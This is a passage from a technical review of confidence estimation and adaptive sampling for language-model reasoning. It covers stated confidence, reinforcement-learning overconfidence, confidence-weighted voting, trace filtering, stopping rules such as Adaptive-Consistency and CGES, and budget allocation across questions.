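Training on labeled answers greatly improves confidence estimates. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.22. A language model trained on graded answers from eight models had an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.02 on the same task.

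### Stated confidence gains from a second sample

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much stated confidence improves with more than one sample. They ran three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. For each question, they took the most common answer, averaged the confidence stated in the samples that gave it, and computed the share of all samples that gave it. A combined score weighted the two equally. The table shows the average AUROC.

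| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science, health, economics, engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law, business and others | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples beat either signal alone from eight samples in all three groups. This is probably partly because two samples either agree or don't, which leaves most questions tied on agreement, and stated confidence then orders the questions within each tie. Consistent with this explanation, almost any mixture of the two signals worked as well as equal weights, and the gain was largest where the signals were least correlated.

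These figures compare answers to different questions, so they don't show that we can use stated confidence to choose between 42 and 36. If stated confidence averaged 0.90 across the six traces that answer 42, the combined score for that wrong answer would be (0.75 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.83. Results also vary with the prompt. In a separate comparison of six ways to obtain a stated confidence, the average AUROC in mathematics ranged from 0.68 to 0.74, and simply asking for a number did nearly as well as the best of the more elaborate prompts.

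### Reinforcement learning makes models overconfident

Del and colleagues measured only how the scores ranked the answers, because the confidence a model states often does not match its accuracy. Token probabilities have a similar problem, and training for reasoning can make it worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable.

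Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way, with its long reasoning mode off, and its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The ordinary ECE can fall just because a model gets more questions right, so they also computed the calibration error using only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, a modest increase on a test with only 30 problems. Much of the overconfidence was there before the training, and every model they tested on another contest had an ECE above 0.3.

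Their explanation starts from the reward, which is 1 for a trace with a correct answer and 0 for any other. The expected reward on a question x is then the total probability of the correct traces:

J = Σ_{y correct} π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes trace y. A model that puts all its probability on one correct trace reaches the maximum of 1. Ma and colleagues claim that every optimum has this form, but that is too strong, because any spread of probability over several correct traces also gives 1. The reward permits a collapse onto one trace, and does nothing to prevent it, but doesn't require it. If the model is equally certain on unfamiliar questions, where the favored trace may be wrong, it will be overconfident.

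A second result is that adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward can conflict with training for accuracy. If more confident traces tend to be correct, a training step that favors correct traces also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering average confidence, so the two goals push the parameters in opposing directions. Two existing methods of this kind improved calibration with some loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead have the model state its confidence after the answer, and they train the tokens of that statement separately from the reasoning. Their method, which needs labels throughout training, reduced the ECE across five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, while matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

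### Calibrating confidence with unlabelled agreement

Zollo and colleagues correct the scale of a model's confidence scores without labels. They draw two samples for each question in an unlabeled set, then record the confidence score of the first (for example, its average token probability) and whether the second gives the same answer. A single pair is weak evidence about its question, but among many answers with similar scores, the share of pairs that agree estimates the model's average consistency at that score. If answers that score around 0.95 match the second sample only 70% of the time, the method replaces their score with 0.70. The mapping is fitted with isotonic regression, which produces a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Once it is fitted, a new question needs only one sample.

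They tested this on 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets, with 400 calibration questions in each. The ECE against correctness was 0.197 for raw token probabilities, 0.268 for stated confidence and 0.069 for recalibrated token probabilities. Recalibration mostly keeps the answers in order, so the AUROC barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647. Their probe, which learned from agreement over five samples per training question, ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.708 and an ECE of 0.084. The same procedure with correctness labels gave an AUROC of 0.732 and an ECE of 0.051. Drawing 100 samples for each new question and measuring their agreement gave an AUROC of 0.836, so a single-sample score loses much of the information in a full vote.

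Let C be the reported confidence, S the probability that another sample would give the same answer, and Z equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The left side is the calibration error at confidence C. Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right, averaged over questions, goes to zero at a rate of about n^(−1/6)·√(log n), where n is the number of calibration questions. This is slow, since halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many questions. The second term is the average gap between consistency and correctness among answers with the same confidence, and their proof doesn't bound it. In the eight-sample example, the wrong answer has a consistency of about 0.75, so it would add to this gap.

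In the experiments, calibration was better in mathematics, where the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.045, than in general question answering, where it was 0.123. When the calibration questions came from one mathematics dataset and the test questions from another, recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for raw token probabilities. In the same test, a probe trained on pairs of samples did slightly better than the raw probabilities, with an ECE of 0.095.

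### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

One argument for using a model's own confidence is that the model may have private information about when it is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on graded MMLU answers, each to predict its own correctness and the other's. When the predictors could read the responses, Qwen predicted both models' correctness more accurately than Llama did. The paper attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scores 78.3%.

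The researchers then hid the responses and asked only whether a model would get a question right, so that knowing the answer would help less. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did about as well on the same task, at 78.2%. Results were similar for other models and for models without the extra training.

Accuracy could miss a small advantage in self-knowledge, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right and a predictor that always predicted "right" would score about as well as either model. However, other results also suggest that a model has little advantage in judging its own answers. Zollo and colleagues replaced the answering model's hidden states with those of a small outside model that read the question and the response, and the AUROC fell only from 0.708 to 0.705. Gorbett and Jana's second model, described earlier, even ranked answers better than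 the first model's own uncertainty did.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asks what stated confidence measures if it is a poor estimate of correctness. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either pass it on to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The model did not know about this choice when it rated its confidence.

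Across four models without long reasoning and two multiple-choice benchmarks, a numerical rating predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the log-probability of the chosen option. The numerical rating predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20, while the median difference for log-probability was 0.02.

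This gap could appear even if the rating were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer rated below some cut-off, the rating would predict that choice very well. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that log-probability could explain. What remained still predicted the choice, but its ability to predict correctness fell almost to chance. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

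In two of Google's Gemma models, hidden states recorded just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, were better at predicting whether the model would later withhold the answer than whether the answer was correct. In one of them, Gemma 4, shifting the hidden states along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. High stated confidence is therefore better evidence that the model will stick with its answer than that the answer is right. Stated confidence can still help rank questions, as Del and colleagues found, because models also withhold wrong answers more often than right ones.

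### Weighting a vote by confidence

Suppose a system weights each of the eight votes by its trace's confidence, and all eight confidences lie between 0.80 and 0.95. The two votes for 36 then total at most 1.90, and the six for 42 total at least 4.80, so 42 stays far ahead. For 36 to win, its traces would need more than three times the confidence of the others on average.

With confidences between 0.80 and 0.95, weighting can change the result only if the leading answer has less than about 1.19 times as many votes as its rival (0.95/0.80). When eight samples are split between two answers, that happens only in a 4–4 tie. With 512 samples, the widest lead that weighting could overturn is 277 to 235, and only if every trace behind the trailing answer had the highest confidence and every other trace the lowest. If a model's confidences are clustered near 1 after reinforcement learning, weighting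 can overturn only even smaller leads.

Althoubi tested weighted voting on the samples described in the previous section. Six methods each weighted votes by one signal, taken from probes, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement or counts of hedging words. A seventh used a combination of all six signals, fitted to labelled answers. Althoubi compared each method with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after a correction that limits the chance of even one false positive among the 280. Before the correction, five comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance alone.

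The lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself, because most of the comparisons had too few differing decisions for any test to detect a gain. But weighted and plain voting also agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so the weights carried a little information. The two methods differed so rarely, however, that the average gain on the 500-problem benchmark was 0.15 percentage points. Fu and colleagues, who favor using confidence, similarly found that weighting votes by average trace confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, with 512 samples each.

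Althoubi also found that a more probable answer can count as evidence of correctness in one reasoning mode and of error in another, even though the model's parameters are the same. In the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, the coefficient of the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with long reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. At 32B, the coefficient was negative in both modes (−0.080 with long reasoning off and −0.379 with it on).

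A possible explanation is that a long trace settles on an answer well before the model writes it down, so the final log-probability measures how firmly the trace has settled. Bahuguna similarly found that confidence was as high in samples that disagreed with the majority as in those that agreed. The reversal doesn't show that ranking answers by log-probability alone would put them in the wrong order, because each coefficient describes what log-probability adds once agreement, length and the other signals are in the formula. Althoubi also gives no confidence intervals, which is another reason for caution.

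### Filtering traces

DeepConf's main gains come from filtering, which Althoubi explicitly excluded from the test. A filter discards the less confident traces before the vote, so it depends on the order of the confidences, not the size of their differences. In the eight-sample example, suppose the traces answering 36 have confidences of 0.95 and 0.94 and the others are all below 0.94. Keeping the top quarter leaves only those two, so the system returns 36, a result that no weighting within that range could produce.

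But the order has to be informative. If it were random, the two surviving traces would both answer 36 in only 1 of the 28 possible pairs, and both answer 42 in 15. A filter that keeps few traces can also discard a correct majority.

Fu and colleagues kept the top 10% of 512 traces by tail confidence and took a weighted vote. Accuracy was higher than with plain voting in 11 of the 14 combinations. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT and from 82.3% to 87.4% on AIME 2025. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers.

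The average gain over the 14 combinations was 2.3 points, mostly from the DeepSeek model, which gained 5.5 points on average. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 and Qwen3-32B gained 0.4. The contests are also small. AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the rise to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 random draws of the traces, which reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

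Two later studies used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found little or no benefit from filtering. Liu and colleagues drew 128 traces for each of 300 test questions per benchmark. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 93.7% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 74.7% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They suggest that the 13 or so remaining traces were too few for voting to work well. That may not fully explain the drop on MMLU, since five or ten samples often give most of the gain from voting.

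Their own trained network did extract useful information from the confidences, especially near the end of the trace. It separated right from wrong traces better than tail confidence did, and weighting votes by its output beat plain voting on all three benchmarks. But the gains over plain voting were between 0.3 and 0.7 points, or about one or two questions out of 300, and training the network required labels for hundreds of other questions.

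In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Within a single problem, DeepConf's least-confident-window score had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, but it was no better than chance after controlling for trace length. No filter helped consistently. Depending on the score and the share of traces kept, filtering gave 89.0% to 92.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 92.0% from voting over all the traces, and 87.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 91.0%.

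The MATH-500 result is weak evidence about filtering. Only 92.5% of the problems had a correct trace, so a perfect filter could have gained just one problem in 200. GSM8K was a fairer test because 98.0% of its problems had a correct trace. Mallappa notes that the results don't show that filtering fails for larger models on harder problems, where DeepConf's gains were reported. The samples in those experiments had more room for improvement. On HMMT, for instance, plain voting with the DeepSeek model was wrong on three problems in ten.

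## How do rules for spending compute judge an answer?

Filtering chooses among traces that a model has already written, while a stopping rule determines whether to generate another. Stopping can mean either that the current answer is probably right or that more work probably wouldn't improve it. The second can be true when the first is false. If 42 is the model's most likely answer in the eight-sample example, but is wrong, it will still be the most common answer after a thousand more samples. Stopping early then saves compute without reducing accuracy.

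### Adaptive-Consistency on the eight samples

Aggarwal and colleagues' Adaptive-Consistency estimates whether the leading answer would still lead if sampling continued. The full version compares all the answers seen so far, but the version they use in practice compares only the top two, which is much faster and works about as well.

Let θ be the probability that a sample gives the leading answer, counting only samples that give one of the top two answers. Before any sampling, the method treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leading answer and v₂ for the runner-up, θ has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^v₁ · (1 − θ)^v₂. The method stops sampling when the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 reaches 0.95. This probability equals the chance of getting at most v₁ heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

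Suppose the eight samples arrive in the order 42, 36, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 36.

| Samples drawn | Votes for 42 and 36 | Probability that 42 is the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 5 to 1 | 0.938 |
| 7 | 6 to 1 | 0.965 |

The rule stops at the seventh sample and returns 42, which is wrong. When it stops depends heavily on the order of the samples. If the first four had all been 42, the probability would have reached 0.969 and the rule would have stopped there. If both 36s had come early, the count after eight samples would be 6 to 2, the probability would be only 0.910, and sampling would continue. None of these orders favors the correct answer.

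Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule with three models on 17 datasets of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and programming. It needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a vote over a fixed number of samples, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With a limit of 40 samples per question, the rule drew an average of 10.0 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21.7 from Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, probably because Vicuna's votes were more divided.

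### Stable answers and correct answers

Papers on stopping often merge the goal of matching the answer of a much larger vote with the goal of being right. Unchanged accuracy is evidence only that a rule meets the first goal. A fixed vote with Vicuna-13B was right 54% of the time, so a rule that always returned the same answer as that vote would also be right 54% of the time, even if it reported a probability of at least 0.95 whenever it stopped. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their aim as the "stability" of the majority, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.95 for the probability that the answer is correct.

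The threshold doesn't strictly guarantee stability either because, as Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) note in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, it does not necessarily bound the chance of returning an answer other than the model's most probable one. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.55 and another with 0.45. The rule stops on the less likely answer within seven samples about 6% of the time, already above the 5% that a 0.95 threshold suggests, and it can still make the same mistake later. The 0.95 would hold on average if θ were uniformly distributed across questions, but real questions need not follow that distribution.

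A stricter rule that Qiu and colleagues describe does control this error. With s₁ and s₂ votes for the top two of K possible answers, it stops when

(1/2)^(s₁ + s₂) / ∫₀¹ θ^s₁ (1 − θ)^s₂ dθ ≤ δ/(K − 1),

and the probability of stopping on an answer that isn't the mode is then at most δ. With two possible answers and δ = 0.05, this takes a score of 8 to 0 or 11 to 1, whereas Adaptive-Consistency stops at 4 to 0 or 6 to 1. As with the certificates described earlier, the extra samples buy certainty only about which answer the model prefers.

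*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of traces needed for such a guarantee by using more information from each one. On a multiple-choice question, a trace ends with a probability for every option, such as 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10, and ordinary voting keeps only the option that the software picks. The paper's rule, ASC-D, adds up evidence from the differences between these probabilities. When the average probabilities of the two leading options differ by a small gap Δ, counting answers takes a number of traces proportional to 1/Δ². Using the full probabilities can reduce this to order 1/Δ if every trace ends with the same probabilities, but there is no gain if each trace puts all its probability on one option. Long reasoning traces may often be close to this second case if, as suggested earlier, the answer is fixed before it is stated.

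On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, ASC-D used 46.4% to 95.6% fewer traces than rules that use only the answers. The reduction was largest where the gap was narrowest. ASC-D's guarantee covers the mode, which Huang and colleagues define as the answer an infinitely large vote would return. Li and Long point out that all such results share a limit, because consensus without labels certifies that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

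### When the provider chooses which samples to report

Guarantees about the mode also assume that whoever runs the model samples honestly and stops as the stopping rule requires. Qiu and colleagues consider a company that charges for each trace, publishes its stopping rule and shows the customer every answer. They find a simple way for the company to overcharge without visibly breaking the rule.

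In the order above, Adaptive-Consistency stops when the seventh sample, a 42, makes the count 6 to 1. A dishonest provider draws one more sample before reporting anything. If the new answer is 36, the provider inserts it just before the last 42, so the reported count is 5 to 2 after seven samples and 6 to 2 after eight. The rule now can't trigger before 8 to 2, so the customer pays for at least ten samples when seven were enough. If the new answer is another 42, this doesn't work, and the provider reports the original seven samples.

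All the extra samples are genuine, and the customer can confirm that the published sequence obeys the rule at every step. The provider can still leave statistical traces because it inserts some answers and not others. Qiu and colleagues consider an auditor who compares how probable the sequence is under honest and dishonest sampling. This likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful one at a given rate of false accusations, but the provider can run the same calculation and stop adding samples before the test would flag it. In experiments with Llama models, Qwen models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the provider could still overcharge even when the auditor tolerated a false-accusation rate of up to 10%.

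The provider has the most to gain when the two leading answers are nearly equally likely, which tends to happen on hard questions. A customer who sees many samples therefore can't tell whether the question needed them.

### Adding confidence to the count

Counting votes gives every trace the same weight. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReASC, which adds token confidence at two points. ReASC scores the first trace by its least confident tenth of windows and accepts the answer if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise it continues with the Beta rule, but counts a trace whose confidence is z standard deviations above average as max(1, e^(0.7z)) votes.

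A trace one standard deviation above average therefore counts as about two votes. If the first two samples both answered 42 with that confidence, and the first hadn't already met the threshold for acceptance, the count would be 4.03 to 0 and the probability 0.969, so ReASC would stop even though both answers were wrong. A trace with below-average confidence still counts as one full vote, so low confidence in the traces that support the leading answer never delays stopping beyond what plain counting requires.

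The threshold for accepting one trace is an explicit estimate of correctness. With labels, Kim and colleagues choose it using 128 questions with known answers, aiming for at least 90% accuracy among accepted answers. Without labels, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the confidence scores and treat the curve with higher scores as the correct answers. The fit supports the idea that the scores form two groups, but it can't show that the groups are right and wrong answers rather than, say, easy and hard questions. Accepted answers were right 93.5% to 99.4% of the time on GSM8K and 88.3% to 98.6% on MATH-500 across the four models for which the paper reports these figures.

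The results on GPQA Diamond show that a large saving in compute is weak evidence that the answers are correct. With Google's Gemma-3-4B, Adaptive-Consistency used 40% less compute than 16-sample voting. The label-free version of ReASC used 53% less, and accuracy fell only from 30.5% to 29.9%. Stopping early lowered accuracy so little partly because the full vote was already wrong on about 70% of the questions.

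Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, replace the count altogether. Each trace t has a confidence Cₜ, which the method treats as the probability that its answer is right. With K candidate answers, including one category for answers not yet seen, the score of candidate a is

score(a) ∝ ∏(t answered a) Cₜ · ∏(t answered otherwise) (1 − Cₜ)/(K − 1).

The scores are scaled to add up to 1, and sampling stops when one score passes a threshold. If two traces answer 42 with confidence 0.9 each, the score for 42 is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. But a minority can win more easily than in a vote weighted by the confidences themselves. Across all eight samples, two traces for 36 with confidence 0.99 would outweigh six for 42 with confidence 0.70.

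CGES guarantees that if it stops at a score of γ, its answer is wrong with probability at most 1 − γ. The guarantee holds only if the confidences are exactly calibrated and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong candidates. The second condition is especially restrictive because it rules out cases where one wrong answer, such as 42, is more likely than the others.

Aghazadeh and colleagues also prove a result that drops both conditions. Let R be a sample's answer and C its confidence. For each wrong answer k, they define the drift

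μₖ = E[(1{R is correct} − 1{R = k}) · log(C(K − 1)/(1 − C))].

As samples accumulate, the score of the correct answer goes to 1 if every drift μₖ is positive and to 0 if any is negative. When all traces have the same confidence, above 1/K, μₖ has the same sign as the difference in probability between the correct answer and k, so the condition for reaching 1 reduces to a positive vote margin. If the correct answer is in the minority, its score can go to 1 only if its traces are confident enough to make up for their smaller number, and nobody can check that on a new question without knowing the answer.

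CGES reduced the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7 on five benchmarks and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. On GPQA, where confidence barely separated right from wrong answers, it lost about two points, as did Adaptive-Consistency. These figures are somewhat favorable to CGES, because Aghazadeh and colleagues report the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote. Finding that threshold requires labels, and choosing it this way partly explains why accuracy changed so little on the other four benchmarks. CGES also saves more computation than waiting time, because a fixed vote can draw all 16 samples at once, whereas a stopping rule draws them one at a time, using each answer to determine whether to continue.

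### Two forms of solution, or one trace

More samples of the same kind often repeat the same mistake. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ask the model for one solution in words and another as a program, then run the program to get its answer. If the two answers agree, they stop sampling. In their example about bus times, a written solution might subtract 35 from 53 and get 8 instead of 18, while a program might divide where it needs a remainder. These errors are unlikely to produce the same number. But misreading the question could still affect both solutions.

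Two samples were enough for 78.6% of tasks, on average over five benchmarks and five models, but a count-based rule with a 0.95 threshold can't stop before the fourth sample.

Saparkhan and colleagues estimated from 100 training problems per benchmark that when the two forms agree, the answer is "safe" 99.1% to 99.9% of the time. They call an answer safe if it is correct or if the full set of samples would also have led to a wrong answer. If the full vote is wrong on 30% of a benchmark's questions, at least 30% of answers are safe regardless of whether they are correct. The 99% figures therefore mean that stopping early almost never gets a question wrong that full sampling would have gotten right, and don't measure the probability that the answer is correct. Safety is also a weaker requirement than matching the full vote, since a safe answer can differ from a wrong majority. Saparkhan and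 colleagues are open about this choice and explain that high confidence in correctness itself would be rare.

In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a single reasoning trace to decide whether to draw more. They compute the probability of every answer option after each sentence of the trace. A small recurrent network uses the changes in these probabilities, along with text features such as hedging words and logical connectives, to estimate how likely the final answer is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, the system draws more traces and chooses the answer by vote.

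This network does estimate correctness, because it was trained on labeled questions from MedQA, a medical examination dataset. On three other datasets, the researchers kept the network and used labels only to reset the threshold. But even an accurate estimate is not enough to decide whether to spend more compute. If a trace is probably wrong, there is good reason to distrust its answer, but more samples will help only if the vote would then favor the correct answer.

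| Source | Compared with | Saving | Change in accuracy | What the target or guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Fixed votes, usually of 40 | 3.3 times fewer samples | Less than 0.1 points lower | Stability of the leader; an estimate, not a guarantee |
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K | Votes of 16 | 71% less compute with labels, 69% without | 0.1 points lower | Correctness of accepted single traces; stability after that |
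| Aghazadeh and colleagues | Votes of 16 | 58% fewer samples | 0.4 points lower | Correctness, if confidence meets the conditions above |
| Saparkhan and colleagues | Votes of 40 | 9.3 times fewer samples | Higher | Doing no worse than full sampling |
| Xiong and colleagues | Full multi-trace sampling | 72% fewer tokens | 0.4 points lower | Correctness, learned from labels; no guarantee |

Much of the saving comes from stopping early, whichever rule decides when to stop. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, Adaptive-Consistency already used 62% less compute than a fixed vote. In the CGES experiments, it needed an average of 8.6 samples, compared with 6.7 for CGES, and was almost equally accurate. Xiong and colleagues' saving likewise falls to 37% when compared with an efficient multi-trace method.

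### Sharing a budget across questions

A rule that decides separately for each question when to stop sampling can't fix the total number of samples in advance or give unused samples to harder questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen (2026) starts with a fixed total and draws two samples for every question. Questions whose two samples agree get no more, and the rest share the remaining samples equally. For example, with four questions and 16 samples, if the first two samples agree on two of the questions, those questions stop there and the other two get six samples each in total.

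The method derives this split by maximizing coverage, the expected number of questions with at least one correct sample. If each sample for question i is right with probability pᵢ, then Nᵢ samples add 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^Nᵢ to the coverage. When two answers match, the method sets its estimate of pᵢ to 1, which assumes they are certainly right. If a model answers 42 with probability 0.75 and 36 with probability 0.25, its first two samples are both 42 about 56% of the time, and the method then treats the question as solved.

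Coverage can also rise while the accuracy of a vote falls. For that same question, going from two samples to eight raises the chance of seeing 36 at least once from 44% to 90%, but lowers the chance that 36 wins the vote from 25% to 7%, with ties broken at random. Nguyen proves that the allocation maximizes coverage for the estimated probabilities. The proof does not address stability or the correctness of the returned answer.

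Sharing still worked better than an equal split when samples were scarce. At an average of four samples per question, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points across five models and five benchmarks. Adaptive-Consistency, with its threshold tuned to use the same average budget, was slightly more accurate on the two larger models (66.4% against 66.2%, and 73.5% against 73.1%). By 16 samples per question, the new method had no significant advantage over an equal split in any setting. On MATH-500 at four samples, its gains were often smaller on the hardest problems, where the correct answer may not appear in any sample.

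Li and Long derive an allocation from their bound on the chance of a wrong vote when the margin is positive. Let s = −log(1 − (√p − √q)²), where p and q are again the probabilities of the correct answer and the likeliest wrong one. With m possible answers, the bound after b samples is (m − 1)e^(−sb), and one more sample reduces it at a rate of (m − 1)s·e^(−sb). The best allocation spends on each question until this rate falls to a common price λ:

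b = max{1, (1/s) · log[(m − 1)s/λ]}.

Questions with a zero or negative margin get one sample, since voting can't help them. For two possible answers and λ = 0.01, the formula gives these sample counts, rounded to whole numbers.

| Probability of the correct answer | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1 | 1 | 35 | 25 | 8 | 3 |

Most samples go to questions with small positive margins. At 0.55, however, the positive margin is so small that each extra sample reduces the bound too little to justify the compute.

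The formula requires knowing which answer is correct. The practical version instead draws three pilot traces and estimates the margin from their votes. Those votes show how far the leading answer is ahead but not whether it is correct, so the method can draw many samples for questions where the ideal rule would draw only one.

Li and Long tested the practical version with Qwen2.5-7B on 659 GSM8K problems. With a target of nine samples per problem, it used 8.21 on average and made 42 errors, compared with 44 when every problem got exactly nine. That difference is too small to show better accuracy, though the method saved 6% of the tokens. With a target of five, its error rate was 8.0%, against 7.0% for an equal split, because the three pilot traces left too few samples to redistribute. On the other half of the dataset, a much simpler rule stopped when one answer led by three votes or after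 nine samples. It matched the accuracy of 17-sample voting with 21% of the tokens.

Li and Long's guarantee about correctness comes from labeled questions, which they use to bound how often a procedure returns a wrong answer. The procedure includes the prompt, the number of samples, the stopping rule and the vote. The bound remains valid even if a developer compares several procedures and stops collecting labels whenever the result looks good enough. For GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, with a choice among one, three, five and nine samples, 659 labeled problems gave an upper bound of 10.9% on the error rate at 95% confidence. The actual error rate on the remaining problems was 3.9%. The bound applies to the average over similar questions, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

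## Can the form of a reasoning trace reveal an error?

The reasoning in a trace could also contain evidence of an error. In the eight-sample example, the traces that answer 42 might be unusually long, change direction often, or include a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

### Length and hedging words

The simplest such signal is length, where a longer trace counts as less reliable. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested it on six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, using ten datasets made up mostly of knowledge and multiple-choice questions. On average, the AUROC of length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of stated confidence. They also combined the two signals without labels, by rescaling both to the same mean and spread across a dataset and adding them. The sum was the best score in 110 of 120 combinations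 of model, prompt and dataset.

Length was much less useful before reasoning training. Althoubi gives that study's AUROCs as 0.56 to 0.60 for the original models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes how length relates to correctness. The effect remained after they adjusted for question difficulty and for a length bias that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, can introduce. They explain it by the greater number of "forking tokens" in long traces, which are words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to appear where the model has several likely ways to continue.

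Althoubi had also predicted that length would work better for reasoning models, but found no such advantage. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for the study's four reasoning models and 0.878 for the four others. Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi classes as having no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929. The type of benchmark mattered far more. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Everything Devic and colleagues reported falls within the multiple-choice range, so Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format.

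These results show that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training. They leave open whether the training makes a difference on knowledge questions, where Devic and colleagues compared models before and after it. Format is also hard to separate from subject, because all of Althoubi's open-ended questions are mathematics. A better explanation may be that length works when it varies widely with the difficulty of the problem, which is how Althoubi explains the effect of format.

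The length of a reasoning trace may mainly indicate that a question is hard. It also transfers poorly between benchmarks, as its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model, from MATH-500 to the other four. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but the two length distributions overlapped substantially. Usual trace length also differed between models, so a cut-off chosen for one model may be wrong for another.

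Hedging words seem to express doubt, but for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 their count was mostly another measure of length. The raw count gave an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611. Mallappa found much the same dependence on length in DeepConf's score.

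It is less clear whether a trace's length explains the value of its forking and hedging words, or the reverse. Devic and colleagues attribute the value of length to the number of forking words, while Althoubi attributes the value of hedging words to length. Both findings would result if length and the number of these words rose and fell together.

Other signals depend less directly on length. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses the ratio of expressions of doubt to explicit self-checking, which doesn't automatically grow as a trace gets longer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes how a model's uncertainty changes over a trace, such as how steeply it falls and how closely it follows a straight line. In tests of five models on GSM8K and a logic dataset, these features predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

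### Steps on abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues tested whether trace length is related to correctness among attempts at the same question. They drew 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond. To remove the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, they subtracted each question's average length from the lengths of its traces, did the same for correctness (scored 1 or 0), and correlated the two adjusted values.

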